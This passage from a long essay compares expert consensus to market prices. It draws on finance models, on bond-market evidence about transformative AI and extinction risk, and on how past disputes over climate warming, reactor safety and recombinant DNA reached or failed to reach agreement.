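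Palm fits Miller's theory well. Very few Palm shares were available to borrow, so people who thought the stock was too expensive had trouble selling it short. Traders could easily short Royal Dutch and Shell, but they couldn't know how long they would have to wait for the price gap to close.

These cases don't show how often prices are wrong, because economists found them by looking for failures. Lamont and Thaler accept that most foreign shares traded in America cost about the same there as at home. But they point out that most companies have no matching security to compare them with, so arbitrage can't be relied on to set their prices. They add that investors who fail to multiply by 1.5 may also fail at harder problems. That suspicion is reasonable, but without a matching security, an ordinary company's share price can't confirm it in the same way.

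### Does disagreement raise or lower prices?

Miller's theory predicts that shares investors disagree about will be expensive now and give poor returns later. Researchers often measure disagreement by how much stock analysts' profit forecasts differ. In 2002 Karl Diether, Christopher Malloy and Anna Scherbina found that shares whose forecasts differed more earned lower returns. But *Price of Analyst Disagreement* (2026) lists nine works that find the opposite. One explanation for the opposite result is that disagreement is a sign of risk, so investors pay less for these shares and earn more on them later. Arbuzov, Bei and Shvets (2026) say in *Estimated Dynamic Equilibrium Model* that researchers still haven't settled the dispute.

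Low returns wouldn't prove Miller right in any case, because *Forecast Dispersion and the Cross Section of Expected Returns* (Johnson, 2004) explains them without mispricing. It treats shares in a company with debts as a kind of option, because shareholders keep whatever is left after the company pays its lenders but can't lose more than their shares are worth.

Suppose a company owes $80 and will be worth either $90 or $110, with equal probability. The shares will be worth $10 or $30, which is $20 on average. If the company will instead be worth $50 or $150, the shares will be worth nothing or $70, which is $35 on average. The greater uncertainty makes the shares more valuable, at the lenders' expense. It also makes them less sensitive to the economy as a whole. If a boom adds $5 to the value of the company in every case, the average value of the shares rises by 25% in the first example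 but by only 7% in the second. Investors demand extra returns for exposure to booms and recessions, so they will accept a lower return on the shares in the second example.

The dispute is hard to settle partly because analysts' forecasts may differ for at least two reasons. Investors may disagree, or the company's future may be uncertain. The answer may also differ between markets, because even in Miller's model, more disagreement lowers the price if more than half the investors have to own the share.

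### Reading the same news differently

These models need investors who go on disagreeing, and different private information isn't enough to make them do so. Scheinkman and Xiong describe no-trade theorems, which are closely related to Aumann's result. If everyone is rational and has the same prior, private information alone gives them no reason to trade, because a buyer would take an offer to sell as evidence that the asset is worth less.

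In 1995 Eugene Kandel and Neil Pearson looked at what happens when the information is public. They found that investors traded heavily around companies' profit announcements even when the price hardly moved. That is difficult to explain if everyone interprets an announcement in the same way, so they proposed that investors disagree about how far the figures can be trusted. Each investor then updates as follows, where *w* is the weight on the announcement:

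new estimate = *w* × (announced figure − assumed bias) + (1 − *w*) × old estimate

Suppose Ana expects a company to report a profit of $11 million, Ben expects $9 million, and the company announces $10 million. If both trust the figure and average it with their own forecasts, Ana moves to $10.5 million and Ben to $9.5 million. But if Ana thinks the accounts overstate profits by $2 million and Ben thinks they understate them by $2 million, Ana treats the figure as $8 million and Ben treats it as $12 million. Ana then moves to $9.5 million and Ben to $10.5 million. Their average is still $10 million, so the price need not change, but Ana now has a reason to sell to Ben. Kandel and Pearson found that analysts' forecasts changed places or moved apart after announcements more often than they would if analysts interpreted the news the same way.

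Disagreement between individual investors also lasts. Stefano Giglio, Matteo Maggiori and colleagues, in *Five Facts about Beliefs and Portfolios* (2021), repeatedly surveyed clients of the American fund company Vanguard and compared their answers with what they owned. Investors tended to stay optimistic or pessimistic, much like the professional forecasters of growth and inflation, and characteristics such as age, sex and wealth explained little of the difference between them. Optimists owned more shares, but the effect was smaller than standard theory predicts, and a change in someone's beliefs did little to predict when they would trade. Prices can therefore fail to reflect much of what investors believe, even when nothing prevents them from acting on it.

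## What follows if expert consensus works like a price

Traders who know that a share price is wrong may be unable to correct it, and the same may be true of experts who know that a consensus is wrong. Treating a consensus as a price is only an analogy, since nobody buys or sells an opinion. But it suggests a useful way to test whether a consensus deserves trust, by asking whether someone who found an error in it would gain by pointing it out. Economists have also compared AI experts' forecasts with real prices, mainly the interest rates on government bonds.

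### Who gains by correcting an error?

Eliezer Yudkowsky set out this test in 2017 as part of his theory of inadequate equilibria. He begins with efficient prices. They may turn out to be much too high or too low, but nobody can predict which way they will move on average.

Some prices are wrong in a way that nobody can exploit. Yudkowsky imagines a town with 10,000 houses for sale, 20,000 buyers who think prices can only go up, and 10,000 fund managers who expect them to fall. The managers can't sell houses short, so the buyers bid against one another until half of them give up. The managers know the price is too high but can't profit from it. They could buy an underpriced house, though, so Yudkowsky expects this kind of market to contain many overpriced houses and few underpriced ones.

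Yudkowsky then applies the same reasoning to institutions that have no prices. In a simplified model of research, academics want citations and grant-makers want prestige. A cheap project that would improve many lives but bring neither citations nor prestige may never happen, even if everyone in the field knows about it. A selfless researcher can't fix this alone because she also needs a selfless grant-maker. He calls such a field inadequate, even if everyone in it is clever.

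On this view, a consensus about next year's AI test scores is fairly trustworthy, because someone who knew better could soon prove it and might make money in the meantime. A consensus about extinction by 2100 is less trustworthy. If most experts put the risk at 10% and one discovered that it was really 1% or 40%, she could publish her argument but could not soon prove it. Yudkowsky's theory explains how such an error could survive. It doesn't show that the experts are wrong, or whether their estimates would be too high or too low, and Yudkowsky has an interest in the answer because his own estimate is far above most experts'.

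In 2025, an essayist on the Effective Altruism Forum accepted that experts, like markets, are often wrong, but argued that it is hard to spot where. They recommended "disciplined iconoclasm", which means researching one to three unpopular claims thoroughly instead of rejecting the consensus on many subjects at once.

A contrarian needs discipline, as some invented figures show. Suppose experts are wrong on 10 of 100 questions, and she catches 70% of their errors but also objects to 20% of their correct answers. She will object 25 times and be right 7 times, or only 28% of the time. If more careful work cuts her false alarm rate from 20% to 2%, about 80% of her objections will be right. A person who doubts the consensus on AI risk should therefore want to know how often her past doubts were justified, though she may never find out on a question like this.

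### Do scientists gain by dissenting?

The writer Scott Alexander thinks a scientific consensus is "much weaker than a market". Traders make money if they are right and lose it if they are wrong. A scientist may lose her job for disagreeing with her field or get promoted for agreeing with it, whether or not she is right. A reader replied on the economist David Friedman's blog that scientists have every reason to challenge a consensus if they have a good idea and can prove it, since that is how people win Nobel Prizes. Another reader doubted that the wish to make money always leads traders to make useful predictions.

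Both sides can point to examples. Slate Star Codex's *Learning To Love Scientific Consensus* checked the first ten names on a popular list of ridiculed but vindicated scientists and found the claims of ridicule mostly unimpressive. Robert Bakker, for example, who argued that dinosaurs were warm-blooded, had learned the idea from his professor at Yale, and within seven years of his first paper *Scientific American* wrote of a "dinosaur renaissance". But the political scientist Anthony Fowler writes in *Skeptic* that when he challenged an old consensus about political behaviour, a few critics engaged with his evidence and most appealed to authority.

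The objection on Friedman's blog assumes that a dissenting expert "can prove it". A palaeontologist can point to bones, but an expert who thinks her colleagues are wrong about extinction from AI has mostly arguments, and the 2023 debate showed that these rarely change an opponent's mind. Alexander's description therefore fits AI risk better than it fits most of science.

### Matching a market to a field of experts

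The models of mispricing have five parts that correspond loosely to parts of a dispute among experts:

| In a market | Among experts | Where the match fails |
|---|---|---|
| Price | The usual estimate | There are several, and they can differ indefinitely |
| Informed trader | An expert who has found an error | She may be mistaken, while the models assume that informed traders know the true value |
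| Capital | Reputation, funding and time | She can't easily borrow more when she needs it |
| Short sale | Public dissent | It can damage her reputation even if she is right |
| Payoff date | The day when evidence settles the question | Nobody can say when it will come, or whether it will |

Arbitrage usually keeps a share at one price, but nothing similar pulls estimates of AI risk together. Superforecasters and AI researchers can go on giving very different figures, and nobody can profit from the difference.

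In Shleifer and Vishny's model, clients withdraw their money from fund managers just when the price is most wrong, and something similar could happen to a dissenting researcher. Suppose Ana thinks that most experts greatly underestimate the risk, and a foundation pays her to look for warning signs. If she finds none in five years, the foundation can't tell whether she was mistaken or early, and it may stop paying. A sceptic could also lose funding if an alarming incident made funders panic.

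The missing payoff date may be the most serious difference. Palm's mispricing had an end date and was over far sooner than Royal Dutch and Shell's, which had none. Overcoming Bias' *Fixing Academia Via Prediction Markets* suggests one remedy, in which people bet on what a future consensus will be, with bets counting only if one forms. Research funders would subsidise the betting, which would reward people for collecting evidence early. But traders would gain by predicting what experts will later believe, even if those experts will be wrong, and after a real catastrophe there would be no experts to ask.

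Either camp can use the analogy. Expert consensus, like the price in Miller's market, is skewed when one side can't act on its opinion. If machine-learning researchers lose respect for worrying about extinction, their published estimates will be too low, and if people at safety organisations lose grants for doubting the danger, theirs will be too high. Both may be happening in different parts of the field, and the analogy doesn't show which error is larger.

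### How weak experts keep their reputations

In an ordinary market, an expert who keeps giving bad advice should eventually lose her audience. *Pundits and Quacks* (Rudiger and Vigier, 2014) models how this can fail for a while. An expert issues reports about an asset worth either 1 or −1. A good expert has some information about its value, while a bad one has none but can imitate a good one. Traders arrive one at a time. Each reads the latest report before the dealer who sets the price does, and may also have a private clue about whether the expert is good. Others learn about the expert partly from how traders react to her reports.

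This example illustrates the mechanism with invented numbers and leaves out the dealer's margin. A good expert's reports are right 80% of the time, and the public is 80% sure that this expert is good. Ben has noticed something suspicious, so he is only 60% sure. The expert then issues a new report valuing the asset at 1.

| Earlier reports | Price before the new report | Value to Ben after it | What Ben does |
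|---|---|---|---|
| Evenly balanced | 0 | 0.36 | Buys |
| Two more positive than negative | 0.71 | 0.58 | Sells |

If the earlier reports cancel out, the new one is worth acting on even for a trader with doubts. Ben buys, as a trader without doubts would, so nobody learns of his suspicion. If every trader does the same, a bad expert can keep her reputation and influence prices for a long time. Rudiger and Vigier call this a reputational cascade and show that one can begin whatever the expert's ability or initial reputation.

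In the model, cascades almost always end. As favourable reports accumulate, the price rises until a doubter like Ben thinks it is too high and sells, which reveals his doubt. The expert's reputation then starts to reflect her ability again, and the price eventually reaches the value that the real information supports.

A public expert on AI risk may keep an undeserved reputation for longer than the expert in the market model. A journalist who half believes a pundit will still quote him, much as Ben buys, so the doubt doesn't show in the coverage. Profitable bets against the expert ended the cascade in the market, but nobody can make money by betting against a pundit's claims as they become more extreme. The lack of such bets could protect a pundit who predicts doom or one who dismisses it. The comparison is loose, because the model has a single expert, while the AI debate has many who criticise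 one another in public.

### What interest rates imply about AI

In January 2023, Chow, Halperin and Mazlish argued that bond markets disagreed with the AI experts who expected transformative AI soon. Transformative AI means AI that changes the world about as much as the industrial revolution did. They looked at real interest rates, meaning interest rates after inflation, on loans lasting 30 to 50 years. Standard theory connects these rates to people's expectations through the Ramsey rule:

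*r* = ρ + σ*g*

Here *r* is the real interest rate and *g* is the growth rate people expect. σ measures how strongly they prefer steady consumption to fluctuating consumption, and ρ measures how much they discount the future, partly because they may not live to see it.

Suppose first that AI makes everyone rich. With ρ at 1% and σ at 1, growth of 2% a year gives an interest rate of 3%. If people became certain that growth would jump to 30%, the rate would rise to 31%. People who expect to be far richer soon have little reason to save, so borrowers have to offer them much higher interest.

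Extinction has the same effect for a different reason. In an extreme example, Chow and colleagues imagine a person who thinks there is a 50% chance that humanity will be extinct next year. If she borrows $10 at no interest, she expects to repay $5 on average. Borrowing remains a bargain for her until the interest rate reaches 100%, when she would owe $20 on a $10 loan.

Less extreme risks have a much smaller effect. A 10% chance of extinction within ten years, which Hinton thought reasonable, is about 1% a year and would raise the interest rate by only about one percentage point under the Ramsey rule. Real 30-year rates in the United States rose by two points during 2022, which Chow and colleagues attribute mainly to inflation, the war in Ukraine and central banks. Even if bond prices fully reflected Hinton's estimate, the effect could therefore be hard to distinguish from changes with other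 causes.

To allow for uncertainty about dates, Chow and colleagues built a model in which transformative AI has some chance of arriving each year. When it arrives, there is a 15% chance that humanity dies out and an 85% chance that growth jumps to 30%. Without any prospect of such AI, the model gives a 30-year real rate of 2.8%. Different forecasts raise it by these amounts:

| Chance that transformative AI arrives | Percentage points added to the 30-year rate |
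|---|---|
| 10% by 2043 | 0.5 |
| 20% by 2043 | 1.1 |
| 45% by 2043 | 3 |
| 50% by 2032 | 6.5 |
| 50% by 2027 | 13 |

The 45% forecast is based on the work of Ajeya Cotra, a researcher whose estimates many people in AI safety used at the time. The actual rate at the end of 2022 was 1.6%, and real rates had never gone above 5% in the countries and years that Chow and colleagues studied. They concluded that markets were decisively rejecting the shortest timelines and probably Cotra's as well.

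In this model, interest rates can't show whether investors fear extinction or hope for rapid growth. Raising the chance that transformative AI kills everyone from 0% to 100% raises the predicted rate only from 5.8% to 6.3%. A dollar paid in 30 years is worthless to someone who has died by then, and nearly worthless to someone 2,600 times richer, as people would be after 30 years of 30% growth. Interest rates could at best help to settle when transformative AI will arrive, and they provide almost no evidence about whether it will be dangerous, the question that divided the two sides in 2023.

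### Has the rule worked before?

Chow and colleagues compared real interest rates with later economic growth, using inflation-linked bonds from the United States, Britain, Canada and Australia. Higher rates tended to precede faster growth over the next 10 to 20 years. They also compared ordinary 10-year rates with growth in 39 countries since 1954 and found a similar pattern, though inflation makes it harder to interpret. They did no formal statistical tests at this stage, and they warned that many data points overlap.

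A critic on the same forum replied that interest rates and growth were both higher a few decades ago than they are now, so the many observations may amount to little more than two. Good investment opportunities could also cause both high interest rates and fast growth, even if savers did not foresee the growth. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023), in *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing*, answered part of this with better evidence: surveys of expected growth, unexpected changes in patenting, and professional forecasts of inflation from 89 countries. They again found that higher expected growth raises long-term real rates. Earlier research, much of which used shorter-term rates or other measures of inflation, had found a weak or even negative relationship.

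There is much less evidence about extinction, because there has never been a known change in that risk for markets to react to. The closest evidence comes from individuals. When a new AIDS treatment raised life expectancy in Malawi, people saved more and spent more on education. People who learn early that they carry the gene for Huntington's disease, which shortens life, are 30 percentage points less likely to finish college. A few studies found that people who thought nuclear war more likely during the Cold War saved less.

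These findings support the idea that people save less when they expect to die sooner, but none involves everyone dying together. People might instead save more to prepare for a disaster they expect to survive. If investors feared an AI accident that would wreck the economy but leave most people alive, interest rates might fall, and someone using the Ramsey rule would then wrongly conclude that investors were calm.

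### Could the bond market be wrong?

Critics of the interest-rate argument mostly accepted the Ramsey rule but questioned whether traders' beliefs about AI could affect the price at all. One reader doubted that traders at investment firms had estimated the probability of transformative AI, even informally. If no trader has considered the question, the price can't reflect an answer to it. Others recalled that in early 2020 share prices fell only long after attentive people could see the risk of a pandemic.

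Chow and colleagues think it is reasonable to start by assuming that markets are efficient, because investors could profit so much from a mistake this large. They estimate that a three-percentage-point rise in long-term rates would cut the value of American government bonds by about $1 trillion, so anyone who sold those bonds short beforehand could make a fortune. They also give cases in which market prices reflected information before the public had it. In one, lithium producers' shares rose 461% after the announcement of hydrogen bomb tests in 1954, before anyone had said publicly that the bombs contained lithium.

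The lithium example has a limit, since those investors could expect ordinary profits from ordinary companies. The critic who questioned the historical evidence asked what an investor would gain from being right about transformative AI. Consider the case of a machine that pays $100 one day after transformative AI arrives. Its owner will by then be either dead or too rich to care, so the machine is worth nothing to him on the last day before the payout. Nobody would want to buy it from him the day before that, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier day back to the present. A trader who expects transformative AI can profit from rising interest rates only if many other people come to agree while money still matters. The critic thought this would require tens of millions of ordinary savers to start saving less, because even the richest investors can't consume enough to move rates alone.

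Chow and colleagues anticipated part of this objection. They admit that rates could fall further before they rise, forcing a trader to give up her position, as happened to Long-Term Capital Management. They also accept that the bet never pays if AI kills everyone overnight, before the market reacts. But they think anyone who refuses the bet for that reason has to believe both that a takeover would be very sudden and that markets would react very slowly. They add that borrowing cheaply to spend the money now, on AI safety research for instance, makes sense whether or not rates ever rise.

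That answer works for the individual, but it doesn't show that the market sets the right interest rate. A few thousand worried people who borrow more won't noticeably affect a bond market worth trillions of dollars, so the rate could stay too low even though each of them acts sensibly. The critic agreed that safety researchers could use cheap loans but still thought low rates were weak evidence about AI.

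A commenter with many contacts among investors gave a simpler explanation. Investors who expect transformative AI soon bet on it by buying shares in AI companies, because they expect a better return there. Most of the money in bonds belongs to people who don't expect explosive growth. If that is right, low rates do reflect investors' beliefs, but the rates add little evidence unless those investors have examined the case for transformative AI and rejected it.

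Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025) disputes the theory rather than the traders' judgment, arguing that economic growth can take different forms. If people had more of what they already buy, an extra dollar would matter less to them. But if AI made it possible to buy twenty more years of healthy life, people might save more than ever, and rates could fall while growth sped up.

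### What bonds did when companies released new models

Many things affect the level of interest rates, so economists have looked instead at how rates change when news about AI arrives. Andrews and Farboodi (2025), in *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?*, studied American government bonds around major releases by OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and xAI. The July 2026 revision covers 30 release dates from November 2022 to December 2025. Under the Ramsey rule, rates should have risen if investors took each release as a sign of faster growth or greater danger. Long-term rates instead fell, by more than 0.1 percentage points at some maturities, and stayed lower for about six weeks.

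To test whether this could be chance, Andrews and Farboodi repeated the calculation 5,000 times with random dates from the same years. After adjusting for the number of bonds tested, they found that a change this large would arise by chance about 4% of the time when they counted 15 trading days on each side of a release, and 13% of the time with 30 days. A second method, which shifts the bond data forwards and backwards against the release dates, gave 8% and 15%. Sixteen of the 30 dates fall in 2025, so many of the periods overlap, and the evidence is more suggestive than conclusive.

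Andrews and Farboodi also separated the releases by how forecasters on Metaculus reacted. For 17 releases, the median forecast for the arrival of general AI moved earlier, and for the other 13 it moved later. Interest rates fell mostly around the 17 that looked like good news about the pace of AI, but they didn't rise around the other 13. Andrews and Farboodi suggest that even those 13 may have been mildly good news, because forecasts on other AI questions still moved towards faster progress.

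Taken literally, their simplest model implies that the average release lowered either expected growth by 0.049 percentage points a year or the yearly chance of an extreme outcome (extinction or unlimited abundance) by 0.098 points. The second reading is hard to believe. Over 30 releases, the reductions would total about 2.9 points, so investors must have initially put the yearly chance at 2.9% or more, unless other news raised their estimate between releases. A 2.9% yearly chance adds up to nearly 60% over 30 years, which doesn't fit the low interest rates of late 2022.

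Other models explain the same fall without assuming that investors became less hopeful about growth. Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026) describes one by Caleb Maresca, in which AI automates most human labour and growth rises from 2% to 11%, yet the interest rate on safe loans falls to near zero. Andrews and Farboodi explain that in this kind of model, wealth moves towards people who own risky assets, while the households whose saving sets the price of safe bonds expect to be worse off. Chow and colleagues had considered inequality but played it down, arguing that the richest investors' wishes would dominate prices. The two sides disagree about whose savings matter most in the bond market. Rates could also fall because AI improves the government's finances and makes its bonds safer.

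Andrews and Farboodi's results have led to opposite conclusions. Marginal Revolution's *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (2025), responding to an earlier version that covered releases in 2023 and 2024, answered "No", presumably because falling rates suggested lower expected growth or a smaller chance of an extreme outcome. The 2026 version concludes that investors may take transformative AI seriously, because news about AI moved bonds that have no direct connection with it. Björkegren's *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (2025) found that rates fell around releases of models that companies kept to themselves but rose around releases of models that anyone could download. The simple theory doesn't explain the difference.

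In March 2026 Halperin was still discussing why Silicon Valley's expectations of growth weren't yet showing up in interest rates, according to Mercatus Center's *Basil Halperin on Macroeconomic Policy in an Age of Transformative AI* (2026). Interpreting bond prices requires a theory of how prices form, a difficulty that Fama described in 1970. Bond prices are therefore another piece of evidence that AI experts can interpret differently. A low interest rate may mean that investors don't expect transformative AI, that they can't profit from expecting it, or that the Ramsey rule leaves out something important.

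### Betting on catastrophe

Two experts can't avoid the bond market by making an ordinary bet with each other on extinction. Suppose Ana thinks there is a 20% chance that AI will kill everyone in the next ten years, and Ben thinks the chance is 0.1%. If Ben promises to pay Ana after the extinction, she will never collect. She can only lose money, so she has no reason to accept, however strongly she believes her estimate.

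Ben can instead pay first, giving Ana $100 now in return for a larger sum in ten years if humanity still exists. Suppose each of them could otherwise lend or borrow at 2% a year after inflation. Ben needs at least $122 back to do as well as he would by lending the money to someone else. Ana will agree to repay up to $152, because she thinks there is a 20% chance that she won't have to. Any repayment between those amounts looks like a good deal to both. This arrangement is a loan, and it follows the same logic as Chow and colleagues' advice to borrow while rates are low.

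Paying Ana first gives her a reason to state her belief honestly and gives Ben a reason to name his terms, but it solves only part of the problem. Because Ana puts the risk at 20%, she is willing to pay about 4.3% a year instead of 2%, but many people with no such fear borrow at higher rates. An onlooker who saw her accept the loan couldn't tell whether she feared extinction or just needed the money.

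Ben also has to trust that Ana will still be willing and able to pay after ten years. If he thinks there is a 20% chance that she won't, he will want about $153 back, which is slightly more than she will accept, so they won't make the bet. She could leave something valuable with him as security, but if she has to set aside $100 to borrow $100, she has no extra money to spend before the catastrophe she expects.

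## How earlier disputes over science and technology ended

Bond prices and bets have not led AI experts to agree, but scientists have settled other disputes about danger. They now agree that people are warming the climate, and few still fear the gene-splicing experiments that alarmed biologists in 1974. They agree less about how often nuclear reactors will melt down. Experts changed their minds most when someone found a way to measure part of the danger directly.

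### Are people warming the climate?

In 1896 the Swedish chemist Svante Arrhenius estimated that doubling the carbon dioxide in the air would warm the Earth by five or six degrees Celsius. He persuaded few colleagues. Other scientists had two objections that were reasonable at the time but wrong. In 1900 Knut Ångström reported laboratory measurements suggesting that the gas already absorbed nearly all the heat it could, so adding more would make little difference. Many scientists also assumed that the oceans would take up whatever carbon dioxide factories released.

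Better measurements removed the early objections to the theory that rising carbon dioxide would warm the climate one by one. In the 1950s physicists showed that extra carbon dioxide high in the atmosphere still traps heat. Charles Keeling began measuring the gas in the air over Hawaii in 1958, and within a few years his record showed it rising. In 1967 Syukuro Manabe and Richard Wetherald published the first climate model to include the main physical processes. Climate scientists therefore had a shared theory well before thermometers clearly showed the warming.

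The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate research, grew more certain as the climate record lengthened. In 2001 it said human activity was likely the main cause of recent warming, which it defined as a probability of at least 66%. It raised this to very likely (at least 90%) in 2007 and extremely likely (at least 95%) in 2013.

### How much warming?

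Agreement about the cause didn't produce agreement about the size of the effect. Climate scientists express it as climate sensitivity, the eventual warming from a doubling of carbon dioxide. A committee led by the meteorologist Jule Charney gave a range for it in 1979, which hardly moved until Sherwood, Webb and colleagues (2020) published *An Assessment of Earth's Climate Sensitivity Using Multiple Lines of Evidence*:

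| Assessment | Range | Probability that the true figure lies inside |
|---|---|---|
| Charney committee, 1979 | 1.5 to 4.5 °C | Not stated |
| IPCC, 2013 | 1.5 to 4.5 °C | At least 66% |
| Sherwood and colleagues, 2020 | 2.6 to 3.9 °C | 66% |
| IPCC, 2021 | 2.5 to 4 °C | At least 66% |

These ranges describe how unsure the assessors were, not how far apart individual scientists' estimates were. The first two rows also don't show some of the progress, because people can become more confident in a range without changing it. Sherwood and colleagues gave the old range a 93% chance of containing the true figure.

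They combined three kinds of evidence. The first came from satellites and detailed models, which scientists use to study how clouds and other processes strengthen or weaken warming. The others were the warming since the nineteenth century and the climates of the distant past, especially the last ice age. For the sensitivity to be as low as 1.5 °C, all three would have to be misleading. For example, clouds would have to dampen warming, but satellites indicate that they don't.

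The likelihood ratios of the three kinds of evidence can be multiplied together only if no single hidden error could have produced all the results. Sherwood and colleagues therefore looked for errors that could affect more than one kind, and found only one that worried them much.

The evidence against a high climate sensitivity is weaker than the evidence against a low one. Particles from pollution cool the planet, and an uneven pattern of ocean warming may have delayed some of the warming, so modest warming so far doesn't rule out faster warming later. Nearly all the narrowing of the estimated range came from raising its lower end.

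Sherwood and colleagues say they could narrow the range of estimates for climate sensitivity mainly because new understanding let them combine evidence in a way that climate scientists had not been ready to attempt before. Most scientists fully understood only one or two of the strands of evidence. Many studies had also overestimated what a single strand could show, and vague or differing definitions of sensitivity had made scientists appear to disagree when they did not. Estimates from climate models had widened as the models improved, from 2.1–4.7 °C in one generation to 1.8–5.6 °C in the next. Neither Sherwood and colleagues nor the IPCC in 2021 used the models' own sensitivities as direct evidence.

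Starting beliefs still mattered. Sherwood and colleagues repeated their calculation with a different prior, under which every sensitivity was equally likely at the outset. These are the resulting 66% ranges:

| Evidence used | Main prior | Every value equally likely |
|---|---|---|
| All three kinds | 2.6 to 3.9 °C | 2.8 to 4.5 °C |
| Without the evidence on clouds and other processes | 2.4 to 4.1 °C | 2.8 to 5.2 °C |

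The choice of prior moves the top of the range by 1.1 degrees with less evidence, and by 0.6 degrees with all the evidence. This is the merging of opinions that Blackwell and Dubins described, but it is still incomplete after more than a century of research.

In 2021 the IPCC gave a best estimate of 3 °C for climate sensitivity, with a range close to that of the 2020 assessment. The IPCC's *AR6 WGI Headline Statements* attribute the estimate to better knowledge of climate processes, ancient climates and the response to warming. The two assessments drew on much of the same evidence, and Piers Forster, who worked on the first, also helped lead the relevant IPCC chapter. Their agreement is therefore weaker evidence than agreement between two separate teams would be.

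### How often do reactors melt down?

In the early 1970s nobody could estimate the risk of a meltdown from past accidents, because no large commercial reactor had had one. The American government asked Norman Rasmussen, an engineer at MIT, to lead a study that would calculate the risk. His team imagined a fault, such as a broken pipe, and traced what would happen if each safety system worked or failed. If a pipe breaks once in 1,000 years and the emergency cooling fails once in 100 attempts, the two will happen together about once in 100,000 years. The team added up the probabilities of many such sequences and in 1975 estimated the chance of a meltdown at about 1 in 20,000 per reactor per year.

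Multiplying the probabilities works only if the failures are independent. An earthquake that breaks the pipe may also wreck the cooling system, so the true risk could be close to the chance of the earthquake. In 1978 a review committee under the physicist Harold Lewis praised the method but couldn't tell whether the study's figures were too high or too low. It thought the stated margins of error were far too narrow, partly because of limited data and failures with a common cause. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission withdrew its endorsement of the study's summary in January 1979. Two months later, a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down.

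Both sides could cite the accident as support. American commercial reactors had run for perhaps 450 reactor-years in total, so at Rasmussen's rate the chance of a meltdown by then was only about 2%. But his study had warned about small leaks and operators' mistakes, both of which contributed to the accident. It had also predicted that most meltdowns would release little radiation, and this one released little.

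Operating experience since then has done little to settle the dispute. America's water-cooled power reactors have now run for roughly 5,000 reactor-years with one meltdown. If the true rate is Rasmussen's 1 in 20,000 per reactor-year, the chance of exactly one meltdown in that time is about 19%. If the rate is ten times higher, the chance is about 21%. Because the record is almost as likely under one rate as the other, two engineers who began with different estimates have little reason to move closer.

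The accidents at Chernobyl in 1986 and Fukushima in 2011 add cases, but it is unclear which cases should count. Chernobyl's reactor was of a Soviet design that Rasmussen's team had not studied. At Fukushima, one tsunami knocked out the cooling of three reactors, the sort of common cause that had worried the Lewis committee. Engineers learned a great deal from both accidents about how reactors fail, but an overall accident rate for modern reactors is harder to estimate because operators changed their equipment and training after each one.

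### Why biologists stopped worrying about recombinant DNA

Recombinant DNA is genetic material that scientists have joined from different organisms. In 1974 Paul Berg and other leading biologists asked their colleagues to pause some experiments with it. They feared that *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut, might escape from a laboratory carrying genes for a toxin or a cancer virus. In February 1975 about 140 scientists met at Asilomar in California. They had almost no data on the danger, but they agreed to resume most of the work, with stricter containment for experiments that seemed more dangerous.

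Researchers could test this fear in parts. When volunteers swallowed the weakened strain used in laboratories, it failed to establish itself in their guts. In 1977 specialists in infectious disease, few of whom had been at Asilomar, reviewed such evidence and mostly concluded that the strain couldn't cause an epidemic. Wallace Rowe and Malcolm Martin of the National Institutes of Health then tested something close to the worst case by putting the DNA of a mouse virus into the bacteria and giving these to mice. Mice catch the ordinary virus very easily, but they hardly ever caught it from the bacteria. By 1979 the institutes had begun to relax their rules.

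Most biologists had changed their minds within about five years. Their change of mind deserves some suspicion because they also wanted to get on with their research, and a few critics said that the tests had covered only some of the dangers. But the critics could name an experiment that would worry them, and someone could carry it out. Biologists have since performed an enormous number of these experiments without causing any known epidemic. That record can't show whether the early precautions were necessary, because we would expect it whether the precautions prevented an accident or wasted time.

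### Measuring consensus from citations

It is hard to date the moment when scientists agree, since experts who write the history of a dispute often took part in it. Shwed and Bearman (2010), in *The temporal structure of scientific consensus formation*, avoided asking for expert judgement by looking at which papers cite which. Their method collects the papers on a question and divides them into communities that mostly cite their own members. It then calculates how divided the whole network is:

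modularity = share of citations inside communities − share expected by chance

Modularity is the share of citations that stay within a camp minus the share expected by chance. If a field's papers form two equally active camps, half of the citations would stay within a camp by chance. When 90% do, modularity is 0.9 − 0.5, or 0.4. If the camps later mix until only 55% do, it falls to 0.05. A field has reached consensus when modularity drops to a low level and stays there.

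Shwed and Bearman tried this on questions scientists regard as settled, including whether smoking and coffee cause cancer (smoking does, coffee doesn't), and found that the divisions faded as consensus formed. They then applied it to two ongoing disputes, over mobile phones and cancer and over vaccines and autism. *Symmetry Is Beautiful* (2012) describes three paths that a literature can take. Climate research followed a spiral, in which each answer quickly raised new questions. Research on smoking in the 1950s followed a cycle, returning to old questions. Work on vaccines and autism stayed flat, because researchers kept responding to outside criticism that Shwed and Bearman consider irrelevant.

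The method can correct a mistaken impression that experts disagree. In 2013 a judge on the US Supreme Court said that sociologists disagreed considerably about how children fare with same-sex parents. In *Scientific consensus, the law, and same sex parenting outcomes*, adams and Light (2015) applied a version of the method and found that researchers had reached a consensus early in the century that these children fare no differently from others. They add that a consensus can change, so reaching one isn't the same as being correct.

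Three other sociologists objected that the method treats hostile and friendly citations alike. Shwed and Bearman replied that their critics had misunderstood how the communities work, and that sorting the citations would bring back the expert judgement the method was meant to avoid. The reply is partly fair, but two camps that constantly attacked each other's papers would still produce many citations between them, and might look more united than two camps that ignored each other.

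A further problem for AI risk is that much of the argument takes place on blogs and podcasts and in company reports, which citation databases don't cover. AI research seems to combine two of the three paths. Questions about what AI systems can do change every year, as in climate research, while arguments about extinction often return to those of 2008.

### How AI compares

The cases differ in several ways that affected how quickly experts agreed:

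| | Human-caused warming | Reactor meltdowns | Recombinant DNA | AI catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct measurement | Temperatures, gases, past climates | Failures of parts | Survival and infection in the laboratory | Abilities and behaviour in tests |
| Accumulating cases | One planet, but a lengthening record | A few accidents in thousands of reactor-years | Countless harmless experiments | Incidents, but no catastrophe |
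| Shared theory | Yes | Mostly | Mostly | No |
| Organised doubt | Strong | Campaigns on both sides | Weak | Interests on both sides |
| Time taken | About 80 years | Partly open after 50 | About 5 years | Unknown |

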